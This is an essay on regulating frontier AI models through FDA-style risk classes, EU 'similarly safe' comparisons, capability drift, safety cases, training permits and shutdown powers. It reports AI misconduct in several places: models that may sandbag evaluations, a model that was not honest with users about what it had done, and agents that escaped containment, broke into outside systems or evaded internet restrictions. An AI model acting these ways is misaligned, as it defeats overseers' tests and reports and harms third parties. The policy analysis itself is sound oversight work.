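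People at both companies now want shared limits. Pachocki proposes limits that no developer would cross until its monitoring had reached an agreed standard. At Anthropic, Amodei wants mandatory safety thresholds for companies to meet before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams. Shared thresholds would let a regulator compare one company's models with another's, but someone other than the developer would still have to decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

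### Conditions of deployment

How dangerous a model is also depends on what people let it do. A regulator could look at whether it acts without supervision, which tools it can use, how many people use it, and whether anyone can download its weights (the parameter values needed to run it). A reviewer would probably go through a checklist and choose the highest class that any answer called for, since these factors don't add up to a single number. The FDA's draft grid for AI devices uses autonomy in a similar way.

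If the developer runs the model on its own computers, a reviewer can inspect many of these conditions before release. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. A regulator could put the two versions in different classes even though they have the same weights.

The conditions can change after release, though. A customer might connect the model to a company's payment system, or run hundreds of copies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a large group of small models is necessarily safer than one big model. Classing a model at release also leaves out what its developer does with it beforehand. OpenAI now conducts a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to others.

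Open-weight models are the hardest to classify. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and connect it to any tools, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A regulator would have to class such a model by the most dangerous conditions a user could realistically create. But a rule based on deployment alone would put a small, harmless translation model with open weights in far too high a class. Bullock and colleagues also think that deployment is usually too weak an indicator of risk to define a category on its own.

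### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build frontier models, mostly without judging which models are dangerous. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A regulator could check most of this from the company's accounts before any release.

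They compare AI companies with banks. The law often regulates banks as institutions because financial products change quickly, and because one failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one product at a time because a pill that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous through something its maker does later. A hosted model can become more dangerous after release, for example if its developer changes it or fails to protect it from attackers.

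A rule for companies also covers dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a rival state stealing a developer's training methods or an employee sabotaging its safety systems. And the law would not need to define what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and whenever it made a major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk.

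Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a spending limit will miss the companies that make them. They think large developers would still need their own rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

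The larger problem for a scheme of classes is that a regulator can't tell from a company's size which of its releases to review. OpenAI might release a frontier model and a small tool for tidying up spreadsheets in the same week. If every release from a large company needs approval, reviewers will waste time on the spreadsheet tool. If only some do, the law needs a test for choosing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's extra report on major decisions needs such a test too, since someone must judge what counts as a substantial gain in capability. Regulating developers is a good way to decide who has to keep records, protect their models and report to the government, but regulators would still need a way to sort the models.

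### Three models under four measures

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose a regulator drew its lines as follows:

| Measure | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Below 10²³ operations | 10²³ to 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵ |
| Capability | No threshold reached | Lower threshold reached | Higher threshold reached |
| Deployment | Hosted; only answers questions | Hosted; uses tools under monitoring | Users can run it with safeguards reduced or removed |
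| Developer's yearly AI spending | Below $100 million | $100 million to $1 billion | Above $1 billion |

The compute lines are the EU's, which applies some duties to general-purpose models from 10²³ operations. The $1 billion line comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. The other lines are only for illustration. They would produce these classes:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | A leading open-weight model |
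|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Almost certainly III | Almost certainly III | II or III |
| Capability | III, for cyberattacks | II, for chemical and biological weapons | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Deployment | II for most users, III for testers with full cyber access | II when it uses tools | III |
| Developer | III | III | Depends on the company |

The compute entries for Astra and Opus 5.5 are inferences from older models. CSET puts both GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 10²⁵, and their successors are unlikely to have used less. The spending entries are also inferences, though safe ones for companies of this size. To fill in the column for the open-weight model, a regulator would have to collect the training compute, the results of danger tests, and the developer's spending.

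Opus 5.5 is in Class III by compute and by developer, but in Class II by capability and deployment. The capability row doesn't rank it below Astra, because the two models' results concern different dangers. Opus 5.5 might rank higher if judged on cyberattacks, and Astra might rank lower if judged on weapons. The open-weight model is in Class III by deployment even if tests find nothing dangerous in it, but it could be in Class I by spending if its developer spends little.

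Compute and spending are known early, so they can help a regulator decide which models to examine. They are poor grounds for a final class, which should depend on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work under the conditions of its release.

### Should a new model start in the highest class?

A new type of device starts in Class III until someone shows that it belongs in a lower class. US chemicals law has a similar rule, which Bullock and colleagues mention as a precedent for AI. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and anyone who wants to make a chemical that isn't on the list needs permission.

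The best argument for starting models in the highest class by default is that it gives developers a reason to test them, since they must produce evidence to move a model to a lower class. If a model instead stays in a low class until someone proves it dangerous, its developer benefits from not testing for dangers. OpenAI already does something like this default voluntarily. It has said that it plans and evaluates as though each new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks.

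Deciding what counts as new is difficult. A chemical has a formula that an official can look up on a list, but a developer may adjust a model every few weeks. If each adjusted version counted as a new type, Class III would fill up with harmless products. If few versions counted, developers would present new models as updates, much as makers of heart devices have used supplements to an old approval for new devices.

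A narrower default would avoid most of this. A model would start in Class III only if its training compute or its scores on general tests exceeded those of every model the regulator had already examined. If the largest model examined so far used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a model planned at 10²⁷ would start in Class III before its training began. A version of the older model adjusted for legal work would not, unless it scored well above the models already examined. The rule uses test scores to catch models like o1-mini, which perform well with little training compute.

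As regulators came to understand today's frontier models, similar models would no longer start in Class III by default. Reclassification would also need to be much faster than the De Novo route, or a frontier model could be out of date before it left Class III.

### Moving a model up after release

A model can turn out to be more capable than its first tests showed. Without changing its weights, users can write better instructions, connect it to new tools or give it more computing time to reason. The class assigned at release could then be too low, so the regulator needs a way to raise it.

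The FDA's procedure for changing a device's class, with its proposals, panels and public comments, would be too slow for frontier AI. By comparison, OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to the Critical level, though it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

Congress could allow a quicker procedure. US agencies normally take months or years to change a rule, but Bullock and colleagues explain that they can skip some steps for good cause. The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Bullock and colleagues also recommend that any law state explicitly that the agency may update its definitions, because since 2024 courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A regulator allowed to use a quicker procedure could raise a model's class immediately but temporarily,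 and hear the developer's objections in the meantime.

If a hosted model moved to a higher class, its developer could restrict who uses the dangerous ability, or switch it off, within hours. Moving an open-weight model to a higher class would do much less, because people who already had copies could keep using them. Reviewers would therefore have to test an open-weight model with better tools and longer reasoning times before release, and base its class on the most dangerous result they could get.

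## Could a new AI model be cleared by comparison with an older one?

A regulator that had fully tested a frontier model would soon have to assess a slightly different version. Since repeating every test would take weeks and skipping them all would be risky, the developer could instead compare the new version with the tested one, as device makers do under the FDA's 510(k) process. The EU already lets AI developers use this kind of comparison.

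### The EU's test for a "similarly safe" model

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, covers the most capable models. The chapter lets a developer skip some duties for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The comparison is made for one danger at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

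The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the danger to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on quick, up-to-date tests of its general abilities and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

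The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. The table compares this test with substantial equivalence.

| | 510(k) | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What the product is compared with | A legally marketed device, possibly from before 1976 | A model that has been through the code's full assessment, or was on the market before the code's publication |
| Purpose | Same intended use | No materially different way to cause the harm |
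| Differences in design | Allowed if they raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness | Allowed if they could not materially raise the risk |
| Performance | At least as safe and effective | Test scores no higher, apart from minor increases |
| Another company's product | Allowed | Only with full access to the information needed to assess it |
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which reports its reasons |
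| If the older product proves unsafe | No automatic effect on the newer one | New reference or full duties within six months |

An infusion pump should fail the FDA's comparison if it is less accurate than its predicate, but a model can pass the EU's even if it is less capable than its reference. This makes sense if the danger comes from what a model can do, but passing does not show that the model does its job well.

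Unlike a 510(k) clearance, passing the EU's test only reduces some duties. The developer no longer needs independent evaluators to test the model for the danger in question before release. After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model passes for every danger the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report otherwise due on its most capable models. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model and justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

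Most of these exemptions remove an outside check, so the developer judges for itself whether its model needs one. The AI Office normally receives the full report by the day of release, but can let a developer acting in good faith send it up to 15 working days later. CSET criticises how little the public would see, because developers have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market and publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

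The EU has also copied one of the 510(k)'s oldest weaknesses. A model that was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having undergone the code's full assessment, much as a device from before 1976 can serve as a predicate. The developer must still know enough about the old model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

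The code leaves it unclear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can become the next reference. If it can, chains could form in which each model skips outside evaluation by comparison with the one before it. A developer might also use one reference for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, a little like the hip implant whose features each matched different predicates. The limit on general ability makes it harder to combine references this way, because the new model can't score higher than either one.

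### Company triggers and the "step-change"

AI companies have compared new models with older ones to decide when to test. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo one. That meant at least a fourfold gain in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

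Developers that follow the EU code must also repeat the full assessment before releasing a deliberate change to a model if the change materially undermines their reasons for thinking the model safe enough. New tools, further training or more computing power for reasoning could all have that effect. METR (2025) released a sample safety policy for companies to adapt to the code, which includes a section on similarly safe models.

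The White House may also be comparing new models with older ones. In June 2026, David Sacks wrote that Executive Order 14409 was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for "incremental version numbers of existing models". His example of a step-change was Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software flaws on its own. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks was describing discussions he had taken part in. The order leaves officials to develop classified tests to identify the models they want to examine.

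Sacks did not explain which earlier model a new one would have to surpass. If officials compare each version only with the one before, a developer could reach the level of Mythos in several small steps without triggering a review. Relying on version numbers would not prevent this, because developers choose them.

### How small steps add up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's 2026 table shows how far predicate drift could go. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3 and still held the record in June. That rise of 35.5 points took 22 record-setting models.

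If a regulator had cleared every model that scored within 3 points of the previous record-holder, it would have sent only two models to a full review, o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. The other 20 increases in the record were each smaller than 3 points but added up to 23.4 points, about 18.5 of which came after o1.

The number of models stopped depends partly on how the regulator treats models released on the same day. If it looked only at the best model from each day, as Epoch seems to, it would have stopped three, including GPT-5.5 Pro.

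A tolerance of 3 points is less strict than it may sound, because at the pace from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro it amounts to about 11 weeks of progress. It also gets looser in practice if progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so developers can use up the same tolerance in about half the time.

Measurement error makes drift harder to see. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 158.4 to 170.3, is far wider than any single step. Even the ranges for o1-preview and o1 overlap with those of the models they overtook, so a reviewer who cleared any model whose range overlapped with the previous record-holder's would have cleared both. Yet GPT-4's range ends at 133.4, about 25 points below the bottom of GPT-5.5 Pro's.

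The record in this example kept passing between companies. Google did not make Gemini 3 Pro by modifying OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, so comparing them is not like comparing two versions of one product. But the same pattern appears within a single company, as the table of Anthropic's best-scoring models during 2025 shows.

| Model | Released | Score | Rise from the model above | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
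| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 141.8 | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 143.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 144.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 146.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 149.6 | 2.8 | 7.8 |

Each model scores within 3 points of the one listed above it, but the last scores nearly 8 points higher than the first. Similarly, OpenAI's models gained 8.6 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are versions of the same model, judging by their names.

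A more serious limit is that the index measures general ability, not danger. A 35-point rise does not show how much more harm GPT-5.5 Pro could do than GPT-4, and better safeguards may have offset some of the added risk. The example shows only that a rule comparing each model with the previous one can miss a very large change.

### Do similar models carry similar risks?

A regulator may not be able to assume that two models with a similar design have similar abilities. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk-management group SaferAI, gives an example. Early language models could not learn a new task from examples in the user's prompt, but later ones could, which few people had predicted. This ability gave attackers new ways to misuse a model, even though developers had mainly made models of the same basic design larger and trained them on more text.

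Similar scores are not enough to clear a new model either. DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano both score about 146.5 on Epoch's index, but they could pose very different risks because DeepSeek's model has open weights and OpenAI's is hosted.

An overall score can also hide one unusual ability. Epoch AI uses its index to estimate how a model will do on each test, but the actual result may be well above or below the estimate. A model might get much better at finding software flaws while its overall score barely changes.

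Something like this may have happened in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The record on the general index rose by only 3.4 points that spring. This is suggestive at best, because Epoch's table has no score for Mythos, and its general ability may have jumped too. Many of the disclosures probably came from defenders using AI to find and fix flaws, but an attacker could use the same ability.

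A model might also detect that it is being evaluated and deliberately do badly, a risk the EU code warns developers about. If a new model did this on the quick tests, its scores could match the reference model's even though it was much more capable. A hip implant cannot do this in a wear test. Reviewers would therefore need to try hard to bring out the new model's full abilities before accepting that the two are equivalent, which would use up some of the time the comparison is supposed to save.

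The EU's test addresses some of these problems by requiring developers to measure dangerous abilities separately and consider safeguards as well as scores. But developers are responsible only for differences they know about or could reasonably foresee, and a quick comparison is least likely to reveal differences that nobody has thought to look for.

### Are there too many models to review?

The FDA received nearly 4,000 510(k)s in fiscal year 2025, far too many to review in full. Far fewer frontier AI models are released. Epoch's index covers 168 models released since the start of 2023, or about 48 a year, and many of them were never at the frontier. Since GPT-4, 22 models have set records, or about seven a year. Even for premarket approval, its route for the riskiest devices, the FDA received more applications than that, with 88 in fiscal year 2025.

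Model releases have sped up. Epoch's table lists at least a dozen models from nine developers released in April 2026, a rate of about 150 a year. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's compute threshold within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure.

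The same experts backed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. If each staff member had 1,500 hours a year for reviews, the unit could spend 1,000 hours on each of 150 models. That is close to the 1,200 hours that the Supreme Court once cited for a premarket approval review. Hiring the staff would be difficult because AI companies compete for the same people, but the number of models would make full review impractical only if every small adjustment counted as a new model.

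Speed is a better argument for clearing models by comparison. Since GPT-4, the typical record-holding model has kept its record for about seven weeks. A review that took 298 days, the average for a premarket approval without an expert panel, would span about six such periods. Under the EU code, 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations, which is manageable for a major release but slow for fixing a faulty safeguard. Sacks called the shorter access period in the final order "a game changer", because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

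### Repairing the comparison

The simplest way to stop drift is to compare each new model with the last one that had a full review, rather than the last one released. Anthropic's 2024 trigger worked this way. If a regulator had applied this rule to Epoch's record-holders, with the same 3-point tolerance, it would have done eight full reviews after GPT-4's instead of two. All eight would have fallen in the two years up to April 2026, or about four a year. That is a small number for an agency and a reasonable amount of work to limit drift.

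A regulator could instead let developers compare a new model with their previous one, which is usually the closest match, but cap the total change since the last full review. It would need a separate cap for each danger, because with one overall score, a model could get much better at hacking and slightly worse at biology without reaching the cap. The regulator could also require a full review after a certain number of comparisons, whatever the scores, to catch changes that its tests do not measure.

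Either rule needs a stable measure. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models, so Gemini 3 Pro has 153.4 points in one of its tables and 154.0 in another. A shift that small could decide whether a model passed. But if a regulator kept the same tests for years, they would leak into training data or become too easy.

If developers had to preserve their reference models, a reviewer could run the old and new models on the same current tests, an option that implants don't offer. This would also reduce the need for references to expire. Under the EU code, OpenAI could in principle compare GPT-5.4 nano, released in March 2026, with o3, which was released in April 2025 and scores slightly higher on Epoch's index. Age alone doesn't make a model a bad reference, and a long record of use may even be reassuring. But test results go out of date as people find better ways to bring out a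 model's abilities, so it would make more sense to put an expiry date on the results, perhaps a year, than on the model.

The EU already has a rule for AI models that the FDA's critics want for medical devices. If a reference model loses its status, for example because its risks turn out to be unacceptable, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another reference or complete the duties it skipped. That is a long time when the typical record-holding model is overtaken in seven weeks. For a hosted model, a regulator could ask for new tests within days and limit access until they were finished. It should apply such a rule only when the reference model has a safety problem, because developers often retire old models to save money.

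The code also makes it hard to use a rival's model as the reference, because a developer must have all the information it would need to assess that model fully, including its weights. This rules out most hosted models from other companies. The restriction is sensible, since two models with the same scores may have very different training and safeguards. But it favours established developers. A new company has no earlier model of its own, so its first release would need a full review even if it were weaker than dozens of models already on sale. A public agency could reduce this disadvantage by charging small companies less, as the FDA does.

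The code does let a developer benefit from a rival's release in one case. Its rules on protecting a model from theft don't apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This saves developers from protecting models that a thief would gain little by stealing. But if one company releases a dangerous model with open weights, every developer with a less capable model can drop those protections. Comparing a new model with what is already available shows how much risk it adds, but not whether the existing level of risk is acceptable.

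### Where comparison would save effort safely

The best candidates for comparison are smaller versions of a model that has already had a full review. Campos gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku, the EU code requires little more for the two smaller models. Independent evaluators are in short supply, and the code lets a developer go without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators' time is better spent on the most capable model than on its smaller versions.

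Comparison also suits narrow changes. Suppose a developer corrects a fault that makes its model miscount dates. It could run both versions through the same tests of their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and of their resistance to jailbreaks. If the results matched, a reviewer could accept the new version in a day or two, rather than making users wait a month for the repair. If the new version were no better at hacking but refused fewer dangerous requests, it would fail because its safeguards had weakened. For changes that a developer can describe in advance, an agreed plan could make even this short review unnecessary.

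A model that is meant to do more than any earlier model cannot be cleared by comparison, because no model at that level has been reviewed. The developer would have to show that the new model is safe using evidence about that model itself.

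## What would approval of the most dangerous AI models have to test, and when?

A model that can do more than any earlier one has no suitable reference model, so an approval scheme would have to judge it on evidence about the model itself. The FDA judges a new heart valve this way through a premarket approval application (PMA), in which the maker submits results from a trial in patients. AI developers have many tests but none equivalent to that trial, and a model can cause harm before anyone applies to release it.

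### What could replace a clinical trial?

In a heart valve trial, researchers know who the patients are and which result, or endpoint, they are counting, such as death or repeat surgery within a year. A frontier model has no defined group of users. The harm that matters most is a catastrophe on the scale defined in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which could never be an endpoint because nobody can run a trial that waits for one to happen.

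Medical researchers sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome itself, such as strokes. For an AI model, the surrogates are tests of whether it can do dangerous things and whether its safeguards prevent them. Researchers can check over time whether lower blood pressure goes with fewer strokes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check these tests against.

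Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 3 in 10,000. If users then sent a million such requests, up to 300 could still succeed. That estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers look for the ones that work, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a heart valve in patients with heart disease.

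Some tests can no longer measure the strongest models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a law required extra safeguards at 40 hours, nobody could reliably tell which models had reached that threshold.

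Results also depend on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported testing the model on unfamiliar game-like puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, but a regulator looking for danger should use the strongest set-up that a user could realistically build. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a similar commitment by the companies to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full abilities.

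Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes an approval process based on aircraft certification. While the model is training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer's results must satisfy every requirement before the regulator issues a "deployment card", which states how the developer may release the model and which safety measures it must maintain.

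The required tests have to cover the right dangers. Salvador writes that in 1937 an American company tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

The AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could identify all the possible harms of a foundation model in advance. It thinks FDA-style testing works best on finished applications, and that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide for the underlying models. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one to a review limited to a few named dangers. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a proposal for such a review, with federal standards for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that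 escape from test environments.

### Could a safety case serve as the application?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can check.

For cyberattacks, the main claim might be that releasing a model to the public would not materially increase the danger. If the model is poor at hacking, capability tests might be enough to support it. Astra is very good at hacking, so OpenAI would have to show that its filters catch dangerous requests, that staff quickly detect users who get past the filters, and that thieves cannot copy the weights. A failure in one part can undermine the others, because filters offer no protection if a thief can run the model without them.

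This format suits general-purpose models because the developer can match the evidence to each danger, and reviewers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI has set out how it would make a safety case for training new models. Mowshowitz is not sure the plan would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would greatly improve on current practice.

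The flexibility is also a weakness, because the company that wants to release the model writes the argument and can pick convenient tests or overlook a danger. The FDA limits this problem for devices by defining valid scientific evidence and requiring well-controlled studies. An AI regulator could choose the main claims itself, set minimum tests for each, and have a separate team look for gaps.

Reviewers would also have to consider that the model might mislead people. OpenAI found in internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done. A safety case for such a model could not rely on the model's account of its actions, so the developer would need independent records of them. With these precautions, a safety case could serve as the application, provided that the regulator could reject it.

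### Does a model have to be useful?

A premarket approval (PMA) application must show that the device is effective as well as safe. A heart valve is effective if it improves blood flow in the patients it is meant for. A general-purpose model has no single task, so it isn't obvious what "effective" would mean for one.

The AI Now Institute argues that some harm from AI is always possible, so a regulator needs evidence of specific benefits to judge whether they outweigh the harm. It wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and how society gains, measured by more than profit or growth.

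Officials would struggle to do this for every use of a frontier model, and users can judge many of its benefits themselves. A programmer can find out in a week whether a model writes good code, whereas a patient cannot tell how long a new heart valve will last. But the programmer has little reason to consider how the same model might harm strangers. Government review is therefore easier to justify for risks to other people than for usefulness to the buyer.

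Benefit should still count when a model is dangerous enough to need a justification. Astra's hacking ability helps defenders find flaws before attackers do, which is a reason to give it to vetted defenders but not to everyone. The relevant benefit is the improvement over models already available, so if an approved model does most of what defenders need, the extra risk of a more dangerous one is harder to justify. Regulators could also require a developer that advertises a particular ability, such as reliable legal research, to prove that claim without having to prove that the model is good at everything.

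### Harm before release

A heart valve poses little risk until it is implanted, so the people at risk before approval are mostly the patients in its trials, who have agreed to take part. But an AI model can reach outside computer systems while it is still being trained or tested, as models from more than one developer did in 2026.

In July, two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In September, an OpenAI agent contacted a public chatbot despite the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later disclosed another incident. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes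 that none of the industry's safety lapses had caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

A review that began when the developer was ready to release a model would have come too late to prevent these incidents. More testing before release could add to this kind of risk, because testers run dangerous models repeatedly and try to bring out their full abilities. An approval scheme that requires such tests therefore also needs rules for conducting them safely.

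### A permit for training and internal use

Device law handles risk before approval with the investigational device exemption (IDE), which lets a company test an unapproved device on people under conditions. An AI equivalent could cover training and use by the developer's own staff. OpenAI already divides its precautions into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A law could attach duties to similar stages:

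| Stage | What the developer would show first | Duties during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Expected abilities and secure test environments | Test the model at set points; report any escape |
| Internal use | Results on dangerous abilities and on whether the model stays within its instructions | Monitor the model; limit its tools and network access |
| Release | A full safety case | Report harm; be able to suspend the model |

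The first stage resembles the training authorisation in *Certified Safe*. The developer would have to describe the model, provide a timetable and estimate how the model's abilities would develop, and the regulator would verify its safety and security measures. Tests at set points would show whether the estimates were right. If a half-trained model could already do what the developer had predicted for the finished one, the regulator could stop the training until someone had explained why.

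The IDE rules also suggest a way to limit paperwork. Studies that pose a significant risk need the FDA's approval, while others need only an institutional review board's. An AI law could require the regulator's approval for the largest training runs and the most dangerous tests, and let a board outside the research team approve lower-risk work, such as an experiment with a small translation model. The regulator should set the threshold, because developers may underestimate their own risks.

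Parts of this idea are already in use or before Congress. The voluntary 30-day federal review limits company employees' use of a new model during that period, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts catastrophic risks from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from deploying it.

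One objection is that researchers train and test models constantly, and waiting for permission could slow their work, including research that makes models safer. The regulator could reduce the delay by approving a secure facility for many experiments instead of approving each one, but this would work only if the facility could contain the models. On 18 August, about a month before the incident with the public chatbot, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its monitoring and the security of its research environments.

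Enforcement would also be difficult because internal use, unlike a public release, leaves few outward signs. Salvador lists unsanctioned internal deployment as one of the five main challenges for approval, and recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

An AI permit would also differ from an IDE on consent. Patients in a device study agree to take part, but a board cannot get consent from everyone a model might reach. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. The permit would therefore lack one of the main protections in a device study and would have to rely more on containment.

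Opponents can reply that companies already have good reason to prevent escapes, which are embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits. The White House accord leaves prevention to the companies. In December, its signatories agreed to announce controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord may improve their practices faster than a statute could. But it has no legal force, and a company does not bear the full cost of damage to other people's systems.

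### How long could a review take?

If a review took as long as a PMA, about six models could take the lead on Epoch AI's index before it ended. Even the 30-day federal review would last more than half of the seven weeks that a typical leader holds first place.

The seven-week figure covers all companies together, so it overstates the problem for any one developer. Anthropic's best-scoring models of 2025 came about ten weeks apart. A mandatory review would also slow every developer that wanted to sell in the United States, so each model would probably keep its lead for longer. Foreign companies that did not sell there could continue at their own pace. Users may lose little by missing one version. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra's release, Mowshowitz wrote that models were coming out too fast and that it was fine to skip 6.1.

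Reviewers could save time by working with the developer during training. By the end of training, they would have agreed on the requirements and experiments, leaving only the final tests and the decision. Urgent safety repairs would need an even faster route, because otherwise the public could be left using a faulty model while the repair awaited approval.

The law would also have to say what happens if the reviewers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework in which CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate each model but could not block it. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concludes that CAISI's capacity to keep up would limit how well this check worked.

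De Mooy, who also favours release by default, would have each review end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a specified legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons based on published standards. The middle options are useful for hosted models because the developer controls who can use them.

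If the most dangerous models could be released by default once a review deadline passed, developers would have a reason to answer the regulator's questions slowly. The regulator could remove much of that incentive by pausing the review period while it waits for an answer, as the FDA does. It would still need enough staff to avoid causing delays itself.

### Taking a model off the market

The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has less power to act once a product is in commercial use. When a device fails, its maker has to find each unit, whereas a company can switch off a hosted model on its own computers.

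Restoring access can be just as quick. Anthropic restored access to two models on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its export restrictions on them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

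Switching off a model can also cause harm. De Mooy points out that customers discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier. Universities, health systems and banks now depend on frontier models. If a hospital used one to sort urgent messages, a sudden shutdown might do more harm than a minor fault. Approval could require the developer to keep an older approved model ready as a replacement. In some cases, the developer could turn off only the dangerous ability.

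Suspending public access also leaves the weights on the developer's computers, where staff might keep using them or a thief might copy them. An order should therefore specify whether it covers internal use. Anthropic's draft bill would bar other federal agencies from suspending models, including their internal use.

A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so approving their release is permanent in practice. The Blaze reports that the federal review exempts open-source models. The exemption leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most, though it may do little harm as long as open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

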